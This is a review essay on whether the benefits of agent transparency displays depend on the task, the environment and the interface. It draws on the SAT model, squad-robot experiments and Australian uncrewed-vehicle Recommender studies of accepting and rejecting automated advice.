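# Do the benefits of agent transparency depend on the task and the environment, and how can this be tested?

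## What agent transparency is and what it would mean for its benefits to carry over

Agent transparency is a design principle for the interfaces through which people work with autonomous systems. An agent is any system that chooses or carries out actions with some independence, such as a robot vehicle, an autopilot or a program that proposes plans. Its interface is transparent to the extent that it shows people what the agent is doing, why, and what the agent predicts will happen next. The principle responds to an old problem with automation, which is that the more reliable a system becomes, the less likely its human supervisor is to notice when something goes wrong. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review of experiments in safety-critical work, treat transparency as a possible way to ease this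 problem without losing the benefits of automation. About half of the experiments they found come from military simulations, and the rest come from settings such as nuclear control rooms, aircraft and self-driving cars.

### A display built up in layers

One example is the display for the Autonomous Squad Member, a small robotic ground vehicle from a US Department of Defense project. The vehicle, which was simulated in the experiments, carries supplies for soldiers on foot and finds its own way to a rally point. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency and Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2018) describes four versions of the display, each adding information to the one before.

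The first version shows the robot's position, its current goal, its remaining resources, what it has detected around it and its estimate of what the soldiers are doing. If the robot leaves the direct path, a soldier with this screen sees the turn but little that explains it. The second version adds an icon for the robot's top "motivator", the consideration that currently has the most influence on its choice, so the soldier can tell whether a detour is meant to save time or resources. The third adds predictions of the robot's resource use and arrival time. In the fourth, an aura around an icon marks information in which the robot has low confidence.

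These additions follow the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed in a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what comes next. The human factors researcher Mica Endsley had divided it into perception, comprehension and projection, and the SAT model lists what an agent's interface should show to support each. Level 1 is the agent's state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account. Level 3 is the outcomes it predicts, with their likelihood and uncertainty. (The squad-robot experimenters split level 3 in two, hence four screens for three levels.)

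Endsley's levels build on one another, since people must understand a situation before they can project how it will develop, but the SAT levels need not. Chen and colleagues gave the example of a person deciding under time pressure, who may need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, not the reasons. The model therefore allowed for the possibility that different circumstances might call for different information. Experimenters have made little use of this flexibility. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, every experiment in their review varied transparency along a single scale from less information to more. When people do better with levels 1 and 2 than with level 1 alone, the reasons may have helped them, but having more information on the screen may also have helped in some other way.

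The levels are also loosely defined. The 2014 report listed an agent's history of past performance under both level 2 and level 3, and the squad robot's simplest screen already included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which seems to belong to level 2. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, a report on nuclear plant operation, found similar inconsistencies within single displays and between displays from the laboratory that produced the model. Two experiments that both tested "level 2" may therefore have tested quite different information.

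### Visible or unnoticeable

Engineers also use "transparency" to mean nearly the opposite. A builder of remotely operated robots may call the link transparent when the operator forgets it is there and seems to handle the distant object directly. Skraaning and colleagues call this "seeing-through" transparency and contrast it with "seeing-into" transparency, which they would prefer to call "apparency". Boeing designed the 737 MAX's MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down, to work unnoticed in the background. In two fatal crashes, a faulty sensor triggered it, and the pilots fought a system that their manuals did not mention. Hiding automation can still be reasonable in other cases. Electronic stability control in cars silently corrects a loss of traction, and Skraaning and colleagues see little technical case for showing the driver how it works.

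The experiments on agent transparency concern the visible kind, but definitions of even this kind differ. Bhaskara's (2017) review for Australia's defence science agency, *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, defined transparency as the operator's awareness of the agent's behaviour, reliability and intention. The 2014 report defined it as a quality of the interface. If transparency is awareness, a transparent agent improves awareness by definition, and no experiment could find otherwise. Transparency can fail to improve awareness only under the 2014 definition, because a display can contain all the right information without making its user more aware of what the agent is doing.

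### What the experiments measure

An agent's proposal can be right or wrong, and the person can follow it or overrule it. Chen and colleagues sorted these four combinations using signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse how well people tell one kind of case from another.

| | The person follows the agent | The person overrules the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent is right** | Correct acceptance | Disuse: good advice goes to waste |
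| **The agent is wrong** | Misuse: a bad plan goes ahead | Correct rejection |

They also allowed for a fifth case, in which the person rightly overrules the agent and then makes the wrong correction.

Experimenters need to count correct acceptances and correct rejections separately. In an invented case, an agent makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. With the old screen, people accept 80 per cent of the right proposals and reject half of the wrong ones, which makes 64 + 10 = 74 correct decisions. A new screen makes them more willing to go along with the agent, so they accept 90 per cent of the right proposals but reject only 30 per cent of the wrong ones. The total rises to 72 + 6 = 78. An experimenter who looked only at the total would report a gain, although people now catch fewer errors. If the same people then work with an agent that is right half the time, and do not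 adjust to it, the old screen yields 40 + 25 = 65 correct decisions and the new one 45 + 15 = 60. The new screen now lowers the total, although only the agent's reliability has changed.

Decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret. People may slow down because the screen is cluttered or because they have started to check the agent's reasons. The delay matters more when they have less time to spare.

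Two common instruments measure situation awareness. With SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the experimenter freezes the simulation, hides the displays and asks questions such as where the robot is heading, then checks the answers against the simulation. With SART, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, people rate their own awareness. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, SAGAT scores improved with transparency but SART scores did not. They suggest that SART may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

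Workload, the mental effort a task demands, matters because transparency gives people more to read. Experimenters usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), on which people rate a task on six scales, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Some also track eye movements or performance on a second task. In one robot-supervision experiment in the same review, the NASA-TLX score rose mainly because people reported more physical workload, an odd result that the experimenters attributed to the extra reading.

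Trust is the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The 2014 report warned against counting a rise in trust as a success. A person who trusts a poor agent more will accept more of its mistakes, as in the invented case above. If an interface reveals that an agent is unreliable, people should trust the agent less. Transparency should improve calibration, the match between trust and reliability.

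The warning did not settle how researchers used the measure. A year later Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, predicted that more transparency would raise trust, although both Boyce and Chen had signed the earlier report. They divided 45 students into three groups, each with a different version of a squad-robot display. On one trust questionnaire, only the group that saw the robot's status and reasoning, without its projections, gave higher ratings after the experiment than before. The groups did not differ significantly in their answers to questions about the situation. Opinions of the interface are also distinct from performance. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), a test of a screen for managing uncrewed vehicles, perceived usability appeared to drop when the screen included information about uncertainty, while performance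 improved.

### Task, environment and interface

Researchers often ask whether transparency works "in a given context" or "in a given domain". The 2014 report called for tests in several domains to find out whether results are context-specific. But a domain combines at least three things that can vary separately.

The *task* is what the person has to do. Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted their 17 experiments into three kinds:

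- **Judging proposals.** The agent suggests and the person decides. Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, for example, had people manage a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles with an agent that recommended two plans for every mission, a first choice and a second.
- **Supervising.** The agent acts by itself and the person steps in when necessary, as when an operator takes over a drone to steer it away from a hazard.
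- **Only watching.** The person follows what the agent does and has no means or duty to change it. The squad-robot experiments are of this kind, and so are some with self-driving cars.

These tasks call for different information. A person choosing between two plans needs grounds for comparing them, while a supervisor needs to notice early that the agent is drifting off course. It is less clear what a watcher needs the information for. The benefit to a watcher is also harder to measure, because a person who makes no decisions about the agent cannot make better ones. Experimenters can test the watcher's awareness, or performance on a second job such as spotting threats, but if they find no gain in performance, the reason may be that the task could not show one.

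The *environment* is the conditions in which the person does the task: how much time the person has, how serious an error would be, how complex the situation is, how often the agent is wrong, and what the person can find out without the agent's help. For example, a soldier who can see the blocked road gains little from an icon that marks it.

The *interface* is the way the information reaches the person, including its amount, wording, layout and place on the screen. The same reason for a change of route can appear as a line of text or a symbol on the map, or it can appear on a separate monitor that the operator has to remember to check.

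The distinction is not perfectly sharp. For example, adding a second job to a monitoring task changes what the person has to do and leaves less time for the first job. But the distinction is still good enough to show where a benefit might be lost.

### Where a benefit can get lost

The benefit of transparency in a given setting is the difference between how well people perform with the information and how well they perform without it. The benefit carries over if this difference has the same direction in a new setting and, on a stronger reading, about the same size. People may perform better overall in the new setting, perhaps because the work is easier, and still gain nothing from the information.

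If the difference does not reappear, the cause may lie in the task, the environment or the interface. The new task may not need the information, as when a display built for choosing between plans is given to someone who only watches. The environment may leave no time to read it, or no reason to, because the agent rarely errs or the person can already see everything. Or the information may be useful and there may be time to use it, but the new interface puts it in small print or on a screen that draws attention away from the main job. A designer could leave the information out in the first case, save it for quieter moments in the second, and redesign the screen in the third. Someone who mistakes a bad screen for a task that needs no explanation will remove information that people could have used.

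Comparing two published studies cannot show which of these happened. Bhaskara compared early experiments that all drew on the SAT model. When people chose between plans for uncrewed vehicles, their trust in the agent rose only once the display included uncertainty. When people watched the squad robot, their trust rose once the display included the robot's reasoning, and adding uncertainty did not raise it further. The tasks, environments and displays all differed between these experiments. The squad robot's display showed uncertainty as an aura around small icons, while the planning agent's display used text, the look of vehicles on a map and a pie chart. The results may differ because people need to know about uncertainty when choosing but not when watching, but the other differences, or some mixture of them all, could also have produced these results.

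The problem can arise even within a single research programme. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of the Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a nuclear plant simulator. The first two made visible the small automatic functions that manage individual components. In the third, an agent carried out whole procedures, and its activities appeared on dedicated displays. The performance benefits found in the first two experiments did not appear in the third. Van de Merwe and colleagues give both the different kind of agent and the separate displays as possible reasons. Both are plausible, but the third experiment could not distinguish between them because no crew worked with the same agent while its activities were shown on the ordinary process displays.

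Studies also differ in their participants and measures, which makes the results harder to interpret. One study may recruit students and measure situation awareness with SAGAT, while another may recruit professionals and use SART. Samples in the review ranged from 10 to 176 people, and an experiment with 10 participants can easily miss a real benefit.

More studies of the same sort would not necessarily help, because the task and the interface tend to change together. A display for routing a convoy makes no sense in a reactor control room, so anyone applying the transparency principle there has to design a new interface. To separate the effects of task and interface, an experimenter has to change one and hold the other constant, or test every interface with every task.

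## Choosing an uncrewed vehicle: the same task tested many times

Experimenters can change the environment more easily than the task or the interface, because people can do the same job on the same screen with less time or a less reliable agent. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have designed a series of experiments this way, in consultation with Australia's defence science agency. Participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, with advice from an agent that is sometimes wrong. Each experiment compares a screen that explains the agent's calculations with one that explains less.

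### The IMPACT experiments

The task resembles earlier ones from IMPACT, a US military project on software that helps one person direct a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues had every participant use three versions of a planning agent's screen. According to Bhaskara, participants received four intelligence messages before each mission, only two of which mattered. The agent offered two plans, with Plan A as its first choice, and participants then compared the speed, coverage and capabilities of the vehicles in each.

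The first screen showed only the plans. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a wheel-shaped graphic whose wedges represented the factors the agent had considered. The third also showed uncertainty, by making some wedges and vehicle icons see-through and sometimes by adding a line of text, for example that the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed was uncertain.

When the screen showed the reasons, participants accepted Plan A 87 per cent of the times it was the right plan, 11 per cent more than when it showed the plans alone. Adding information about uncertainty raised this to 89 per cent, which was not a reliable improvement. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time. Bhaskara concluded that the reasons alone were enough to improve correct acceptance.

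Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, used a similar agent in a simulated base defence task. In an early version of this work from 2016, even the simplest screen included the agent's reasons. The second screen added predictions of how well each plan would do, and the third added information about uncertainty. According to Bhaskara, participants accepted correct plans most often with the third screen and least often with the first, but the early report gave no statistics for this ranking.

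The results of the two experiments seem to conflict on whether uncertainty information adds anything once people have the reasons. This may be because the displays expressed uncertainty differently. Stowers's agent also stated its assumptions, for instance that a search would be short because the missing man would be found quickly. A participant can judge whether that assumption is sensible more easily than they can judge a bare statement that the effect of fog is uncertain. In any case, the acceptance rates cover only the occasions when the agent was right, so they don't show whether people also caught its bad plans.

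### How the Australian task works

In the Australian task, a map shows a search area, two vehicles that may fly, drive or float, and the route each would take. Three numbers describe each vehicle: how long it will take to arrive, how easily others could discover it, and how much fuel it will use. Lower is better for all three. Percentages show how important each number is for that mission. With weights of 80, 10 and 10, only the first number matters much. With 45, 45 and 10, the participant has to work out which vehicle is better on two of the three. Symbols on the map mark four environmental factors, such as rain, and show how much each adds or subtracts. Only factors on a vehicle's route count.

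The agent, called the Recommender, analyzes the same figures and names one vehicle as Plan A and the other as Plan B. The participant picks one before time runs out, then learns whether the choice and the advice were right. When the Recommender gives wrong advice, it has left out a relevant factor or miscalculated its effect. On some missions it makes such an error but still recommends the right vehicle, so participants cannot simply reject its advice whenever they spot a mistake.

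In a hypothetical mission, arrival time carries 80 per cent of the weight. A drone would take 20 minutes and a ground vehicle 26, but a thunderstorm on the drone's route adds 14 minutes, so the ground vehicle is the right choice. The Recommender leaves out the storm and recommends the drone. On the low-transparency screen, participants see this advice beside the map and the weights, and have to do the addition themselves. The high-transparency screen adds a table that labels each vehicle "better" or "poorer" on each measure. It also adds bar graphs of the Recommender's scores, with a symbol above each bar for every factor included in the calculation. The drone's bar would show 20, and a green outline would mark it as the better one. The only sign of the mistake would be the missing storm symbol above the bar.

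The fuller screen therefore saves people the arithmetic when the Recommender is right. When the Recommender is wrong, the arithmetic on the screen is wrong in the same way, and people find out only if they compare the graph with the map.

### More good advice accepted, but no more bad advice caught

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports how often participants correctly accepted and correctly rejected the Recommender's advice. Each of 131 undergraduates completed 200 missions, 100 with each screen, using a Recommender that was right 75 per cent of the time. About half of the students also saw how confident the Recommender was. Among the 64 who did not, the fuller screen raised correct acceptances from 85 to 91 per cent, while correct rejections barely changed, from 72 to 73 per cent. With the fuller screen, correct decisions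 took 10.7 seconds on average instead of 11.9, and participants rated their workload slightly lower.

At that level of reliability, these rates mean about 82 correct decisions per 100 missions with the sparse screen and 86 or 87 with the fuller one. The same students had chosen correctly 84 per cent of the time during 20 practice missions without the Recommender. By this rough comparison, they did no better with advice that came with little explanation than on their own, and only a little better with advice that was fully explained. The comparison probably overstates the Recommender's benefit, because the students did the unaided missions first, when they had the least experience.

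Signal detection theory helps to show what changed. Let H be the proportion of right proposals that people accept and F the proportion of wrong proposals that they accept. The function z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, measures how well people tell right proposals from wrong ones. Bias, c, is negative when people lean towards agreeing whatever the proposal. In the figures above, H rose from 85 to 91 per cent while F went from 28 to 27. If participants had become more inclined to agree but no more sensitive, accepting 91 per cent of right proposals would have meant accepting about 39 per cent of wrong ones. They accepted only 27 per cent, and their average d′ rose from 1.79 to 2.18. Their bias towards agreeing also grew, with c moving from −0.23 to −0.40. Nearly all of the improvement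 was in accepting more right proposals, although participants could have used their greater sensitivity to reject more wrong ones.

Tatasciore and colleagues describe a less positive result from a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, which also involved managing uncrewed vehicles. In that experiment, more transparency made people more willing to agree with advice, lowered correct rejections, and reduced sensitivity, which is the ability to tell good advice from bad.

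### Changing the conditions

An interaction is a change in how much the fuller screen helps people, not in how well they perform overall. Suppose people with plenty of time make 80 per cent of their decisions correctly with the sparse screen and 85 per cent with the fuller one. If they score 70 and 75 per cent when hurried, both scores have fallen by 10 points, but the fuller screen still adds 5, so there is no interaction. If they score 70 and 83 per cent, the fuller screen adds 13 points and makes up for most of the loss, so there is an interaction.

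Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, used money to make some decisions riskier than others. Participants could check the advice with a calculator, but paid a penalty each time. When the stakes were high, they checked more, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported more workload. The more transparent display did not make their decisions more accurate, but with it they used the calculator less and did not take the extra time that they otherwise spent on high-risk decisions. Transparency and risk therefore interacted in their effect on speed, but no interaction improved accuracy.

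Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking as a benefit. This is reasonable if people were checking the figures by eye and no longer needed the calculator. But they may also have trusted the fuller screen without checking it, which would be dangerous with an agent whose errors are hard to see on the screen. We cannot tell which happened from calculator use alone.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, varied the stakes again, with 73 students and the same kind of incentive. This time risk did not affect accuracy, decision time or the effect of the fuller screen. The researchers doubt that students ignored the stakes, since the incentive had worked before. But because high stakes did not worsen performance, the experiment could not test whether transparency repairs that harm.

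Time pressure had a clearer effect. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, people used the advice less accurately and reported more workload. The fuller screen improved accuracy but did not offset the loss from the shorter deadline, even though it does the calculations for the user. Tatasciore and Loft suggest that people in a hurry process the additional information differently. An earlier experiment in which participants did a second task at the same time had a similar result, according to the 2025 paper by Tatasciore and colleagues. These experiments do not support the idea that an explanation can compensate for a lack of time.

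### When the agent is less reliable

The clearest interaction is between transparency and reliability. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) divided 193 people, mostly students, into four groups of about 48. The Recommender's information and advice were both right on 65 per cent of missions for two groups and on 90 per cent for the other two. At each level of reliability, one group had a medium-transparency screen and the other a high-transparency one. The medium screen showed the Recommender's final scores and which vehicle it rated better, and the high screen also showed how it arrived at the scores.

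Participants had up to 60 seconds to choose a vehicle and state whether the Recommender's information was accurate. Gegoff and colleagues counted an acceptance as correct only when people got both answers right. On this measure, the high-transparency groups scored 94 per cent and the medium-transparency groups 88 per cent. The high-transparency groups also made correct decisions faster, taking 13.5 seconds compared with 18.

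Most of the gain came with the less reliable agent. On the medium-transparency screen, people with the 65 per cent agent scored about one standard deviation lower than people with the 90 per cent agent. On the high-transparency screen, the difference was not statistically significant. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency protects against disuse because it helps people recognise when an agent is right, even if they have often seen it fail.

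I would qualify this conclusion in two ways.

Part of the interaction may be a ceiling effect, because people with the 90 per cent agent already scored around 90 per cent on the medium screen and had little room to improve. On the strict measure, a person who accepted good advice but misjudged the information behind it also scored the same as one who rejected the advice, although only rejecting it is disuse. Differences between the missions do not explain the result, because the effects were the same or stronger in the 90 missions that were identical for all groups.

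The high-transparency screen gave no such protection against misuse. With the 90 per cent agent, people rejected 65 per cent of its wrong advice on the high-transparency screen and 67 per cent on the medium one. With the 65 per cent agent and the high-transparency screen, they rejected 76 per cent. The interaction between transparency and reliability was not significant for correct rejections, so these figures do not establish that a detailed screen makes people complacent about a reliable agent. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the screen less closely when the agent was usually right, but they could not confirm this without tracking where people looked.

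### Prompting people to look more closely

If people do not examine the explanation closely enough, a signal at the right moment might help. In the 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, the other 67 students saw each recommendation with a label showing whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They had learned that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent, and the labels were accurate. The researchers hoped that the lower label would prompt students to check the explanation when they most needed it, making the fuller screen more useful.

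The students accepted more advice, both good and bad, when the labels showed high confidence. They accepted 91 per cent of good advice, compared with 87 per cent when confidence was lower, but rejected only 64 per cent of bad advice, compared with 74 per cent. The labels affected how willing students were to agree but did not improve their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell good advice from bad, and overall performance did not change. The fuller screen raised correct acceptances by about 4 percentage points with the labels and 6 without, a difference that was borderline statistically significant and opposite to what the researchers had hoped for. The gain in sensitivity from the fuller screen did not differ reliably with and without the labels.

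A more direct prompt did no better. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), some participants received a message when their trust in the agent was inappropriate, telling them to take their time and check the display carefully. The fuller screen improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust. The messages did not improve accuracy or increase the benefit of the fuller screen.

In their 2025 experiments, Tatasciore and colleagues let students choose when to see the explanation. The researchers reasoned that someone who asks for information is more likely to use it. Students asked for the fuller screen on 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, which had 88 participants. Sixteen per cent of students never asked for it in the first experiment, and 24 per cent never did in the second. In the first experiment, students tended to ask when a mission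 looked hard, rating those missions 5.5 out of 10 for difficulty on average, compared with 3.9 for the others.

Participants were no better at telling good advice from bad when they had the choice than with either fixed screen. With the choice, they accepted more good advice than with the sparse screen, but no more than when the fuller screen was always on. This was a weak test of the idea, because participants' overall ability to tell good advice from bad did not differ significantly between the fixed screens in either experiment.

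| Condition | Effect on performance overall | Effect on the benefit of the fuller screen |
|---|---|---|
| Higher stakes | More wrong advice rejected in one experiment, no effect in another | Saved time on risky decisions in the first experiment only |
| 12 seconds instead of 25 | Lower accuracy, higher workload | Did not offset the loss |
| Less reliable agent | Fewer correct acceptances, slower decisions | Larger gain in correct acceptances |
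| Confidence labels | No overall effect | No clear change |
| Messages about trust | No gain in accuracy | No increase |
| Choice of screen | No gain in sensitivity | Not an interaction, since the choice replaces the fixed screens |

The experiments may have missed modest changes in the fuller screen's benefit under some of the conditions where the entries report no change. Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that 73 people would give them a 95 per cent chance of detecting a benefit of the size they had seen before. Detecting a change in that benefit, such as a drop by half, usually takes many more people.

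### How far the results carry over

The finding that people accept more good advice with the fuller screen has held up fairly well under changed conditions, but it may not carry over to other tasks. In every experiment, people judged a proposal with two options and one correct answer, which they could work out from numbers on the same monitor. They usually learned straight away whether they had been right. A supervisor who must notice that a vehicle is drifting off course has no proposal to accept, and may not find out for hours whether stepping in was necessary. The experiments kept these features of the task constant, so they cannot show which of them the benefit depends on.

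Even small changes to the task may matter. In the first of the 2025 experiments, students had six seconds to study each mission before the advice appeared, and the two fixed screens alternated at random. The fuller screen raised correct acceptances from 88 to 92 per cent but did not improve sensitivity. For the second experiment, the researchers removed the preview and gave each screen its own block of missions, to match their earlier work. The results were closer to the earlier ones than those of the first experiment. But the researchers had also dropped the difference in stakes, so it is unclear which of the three changes was responsible.

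Practice may also matter. In the second experiment, the fuller screen did not improve sensitivity among students who used it in their first block of 50 missions. Among those who used it in the third and last block, it gave a moderate advantage of 0.6 standard deviations. These results are only suggestive, because each comparison was between different people and included fewer than 60 of them. But they fit the idea that people need time to learn to read the display. If so, a short experiment with beginners would underestimate the benefit to professionals.

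An experienced operator may instead do the sums at a glance and gain little from seeing the agent's. The participants were mostly undergraduates, working for course credit or small payments after less than an hour of instruction, and the researchers acknowledge that experts may differ from them in skill and motivation. They also point out that real operators handle more complex information and several jobs at once.

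The most troubling result for designers is that the fuller screen did not help people reject wrong advice. When Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments, it increased correct acceptances and the tendency to agree, but not correct rejections. The pool apparently leaves out the 2021 experiment in which sensitivity fell, since the four earlier experiments it includes all showed gains. In the 2024 experiment, people accepted about 7 of every 25 wrong recommendations with either screen. The extra information mainly stopped people from overruling an agent that was right. This is useful, but much of the case for transparency is that it helps people notice when an agent is wrong.

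One explanation is that a recommendation gives people an answer before they have examined the evidence, and they then use the rest of the screen to confirm it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deciphering Automation Transparency* by removing the recommendation but keeping the information.

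## Showing the information without the recommendation

In the Australian experiments described so far, the explanation always appeared with advice. People who chose better with the fuller screen may have understood the Recommender's advice better. Or they may have used its bar graphs to pick a vehicle themselves and mostly ignored the advice. Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by removing the advice.

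Gegoff and colleagues randomly divided 142 students into three groups. One group of 46 saw only the map and the weights. The other two groups of 48 also saw information about the system's calculations, a medium amount in one group and a high amount in the other. Every student completed 120 missions, 60 with a recommendation and 60 without, and the researchers varied which block came first.

They predicted that the extra information would help more when there was no recommendation, because people would expect to gain more from studying it.

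### One mission with six possible screens

Consider an invented mission in which arrival time and discoverability each carry 45 per cent of the weight and fuel carries 10. A drone scores 22 for time, 40 for discoverability and 35 for fuel, where lower is better. A ground vehicle scores 30, 46 and 25. The drone looks better, but wind on its route adds 12 to its time score, raising it to 34. The ground vehicle then wins on time and fuel and is the right choice. The system adds only 2 for the wind, which gives the drone a time score of 24, so it favours the drone.

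Students with no extra information have to do the sum from the map. In the recommendation block, they also see the recommended drone drawn larger and outlined in yellow. Nothing on the screen explains the recommendation, so they can catch the mistake only by working out the answer themselves and disagreeing.

With medium information, a bar shows the drone's time as 24 without its parts, so a student has to add 22 and 12 to see that it is wrong. With high information, the wind symbol appears above the bar next to "22 + 2", so the student only needs to notice that the map has 12 where the graph has 2. When there is no recommendation, the bars contain the same mistake, but neither vehicle has an outline.

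The system recommended the wrong vehicle on 17.5 per cent of missions. On a similar share, it made a smaller error that did not change the answer, such as adding 10 for the wind instead of 12. After choosing a vehicle, students in the medium and high groups had three seconds to say whether the system's information was accurate. Gegoff and colleagues used these answers as a sign of how closely the students had examined the information. The group without extra information had nothing to judge, so they saw a black screen for three seconds instead.

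### Better choices with advice

Students chose the right vehicle on 89 per cent of missions with a recommendation and 85 per cent without. In the recommendation block, students with extra information chose correctly 91 per cent of the time, which was 4 to 5 percentage points, or about half a standard deviation, better than those without it. In the block without recommendations, students with extra information chose correctly 86 per cent of the time, not reliably better than those without it. The high-information group was no more accurate than the medium-information group in either block.

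| Measure | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation | No extra information | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right vehicle chosen | 85% | 89% | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Time for a correct decision | 17.4 s | 16.1 s | 14.2 s | 19.9 s | 15.7 s |
| Workload (0–100) | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | 51.3 | 59.3 | 52.9 |
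| Accuracy of information judged correctly | 94% | 93% | Not measured | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Trust (1–5) | No reliable difference | No reliable difference | Not compared | 2.14 | 2.57 |
| Usability (0–100) | 58.5 | 61.5 | Not compared | 57.4 | 62.6 |

The accuracy results were the opposite of what was predicted. Gegoff and colleagues concluded that the information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. The two separate comparisons fit that description, but they do not establish that the recommendation changed the benefit. The direct test of that interaction was far from significant (p = 0.28). A rough calculation from the published averages gives a benefit of 0 to 2 points without a recommendation, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. The true benefit could therefore be nearly the same in both blocks.

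The comparison between some extra information and none is also confounded, because only the groups with extra information had to judge its accuracy and received feedback on those judgments. Being asked to look for errors 120 times may have made them more careful with advice, and may also explain why they took longer. The comparison between medium and high information avoids this problem because both groups had to make these judgments. Students with high information took about four seconds less per correct decision than those with medium information and had a lower workload, probably because they could check the parts of a sum without redoing it.

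Students trusted the high-information system more whether or not it gave recommendations, although average trust was below the midpoint of the scale. In the recommendation block, the questionnaire did not measure trust in the advice separately from trust in the graphs.

### Did people look harder without advice?

The researchers suggest that people process information more when they expect it to help. Their main evidence is that students judged the agent's accuracy better without a recommendation. The difference was statistically significant but only about one percentage point, or less than one extra correct judgment in 60 missions. The workload results also fit this idea. Students with extra information reported more workload than students with none, but only when there was no recommendation. However, the interaction between information and recommendation was not significant for workload.

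The experiment may have understated the effect. Students knew in both blocks that they would have to judge the information, so they had a reason to check it even when the system had given them an answer. They also had little room to improve on 93 per cent. Operators who are not asked about errors might check much less once a recommendation appears.

The account does not explain the students' choices, even if it is right about effort. Without a recommendation, students with extra information judged its accuracy correctly 94 per cent of the time but picked the right vehicle only 86 per cent of the time. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because a student who called everything accurate would have been right on about two thirds of missions. Still, the difference suggests that spotting errors was not the main difficulty. Students also had to combine three measures using the weights,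 and on 60 per cent of missions this meant checking which vehicle did better on two of the measures.

A recommendation does this last step, so students can use it to catch their own slips. Someone who always followed the system would have been right 82.5 per cent of the time. Students were right 86 per cent of the time with the extra information alone, and 91 per cent with the recommendation as well. One would expect this if students and the system tended to make mistakes on different missions, and the graphs helped students decide which was wrong when they disagreed.

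Analyzing the missions with right advice separately from those with wrong advice would test this reading. Missions with right advice outnumber those with wrong advice by almost five to one, so the total could rise even if recommendations made students worse at the missions with wrong advice, as in the earlier invented example of an agent with 100 proposals.

### Explanations without answers in other tasks

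A nutrition quiz provides stronger evidence that recommendations discourage close reading. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, and later tested them on the same fact with a new pair of meals. They scored improvement from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum possible).

In one experiment, people saw a recommendation with an explanation, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. They chose better while they had this help, but their later improvement was 0.21, about the same as the 0.19 from only getting feedback on whether their answers were right. In another experiment, people saw only the explanation and had to work out which meal it favoured. Their later improvement was 0.34, compared with 0.14 from that feedback alone, and a replication supported the finding.

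This fits the idea that people think harder about an explanation when it does not come with the answer. But the two kinds of help were tested in separate experiments, and the green arrows on the screen pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer otherwise. The simulated assistant also never made a mistake, so the study cannot show whether deeper reading helps people catch errors.

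Explanations without recommendations improved choices in the quiz but produced no reliable gain in the vehicle experiment, possibly because the quiz explanations gave people facts they may not have known. In the vehicle experiment, students could calculate everything in the bar graphs from the map.

Eye tracking can show more directly what people examine. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), people who saw explanations with an AI system's advice spent more time looking at the explanations and less at the shift plan they were deciding about. The explanations did not change how much of the advice they accepted. The researchers concluded that the explanations had replaced independent checking, though gaze alone cannot show how well people checked. In the vehicle task, people who shifted their attention away from the map in this way would miss the system's errors.

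Self-reports suggest something similar. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants agreed with an AI system's advice 50 per cent of the time when they said they had used the evidence, and 64 per cent when they said they had not. Without the evidence, they most often relied on the system's explanation. But participants chose when to use the evidence, and may have done so because they already doubted the advice.

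*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people make better decisions when a display gives them information without a recommendation. In 12 simulated emergencies, 35 medical providers decided whether each injured child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. One display collected the patient's findings as a voice reported them. A second display also gave recommendations at the end, three quarters of which were correct. Information and recommendations together multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.8 compared with no support. Information alone did not reliably improve decisions. However, as in the vehicle task, the difference between the two displays was not significant, so the study does not establish that one is better than the other.

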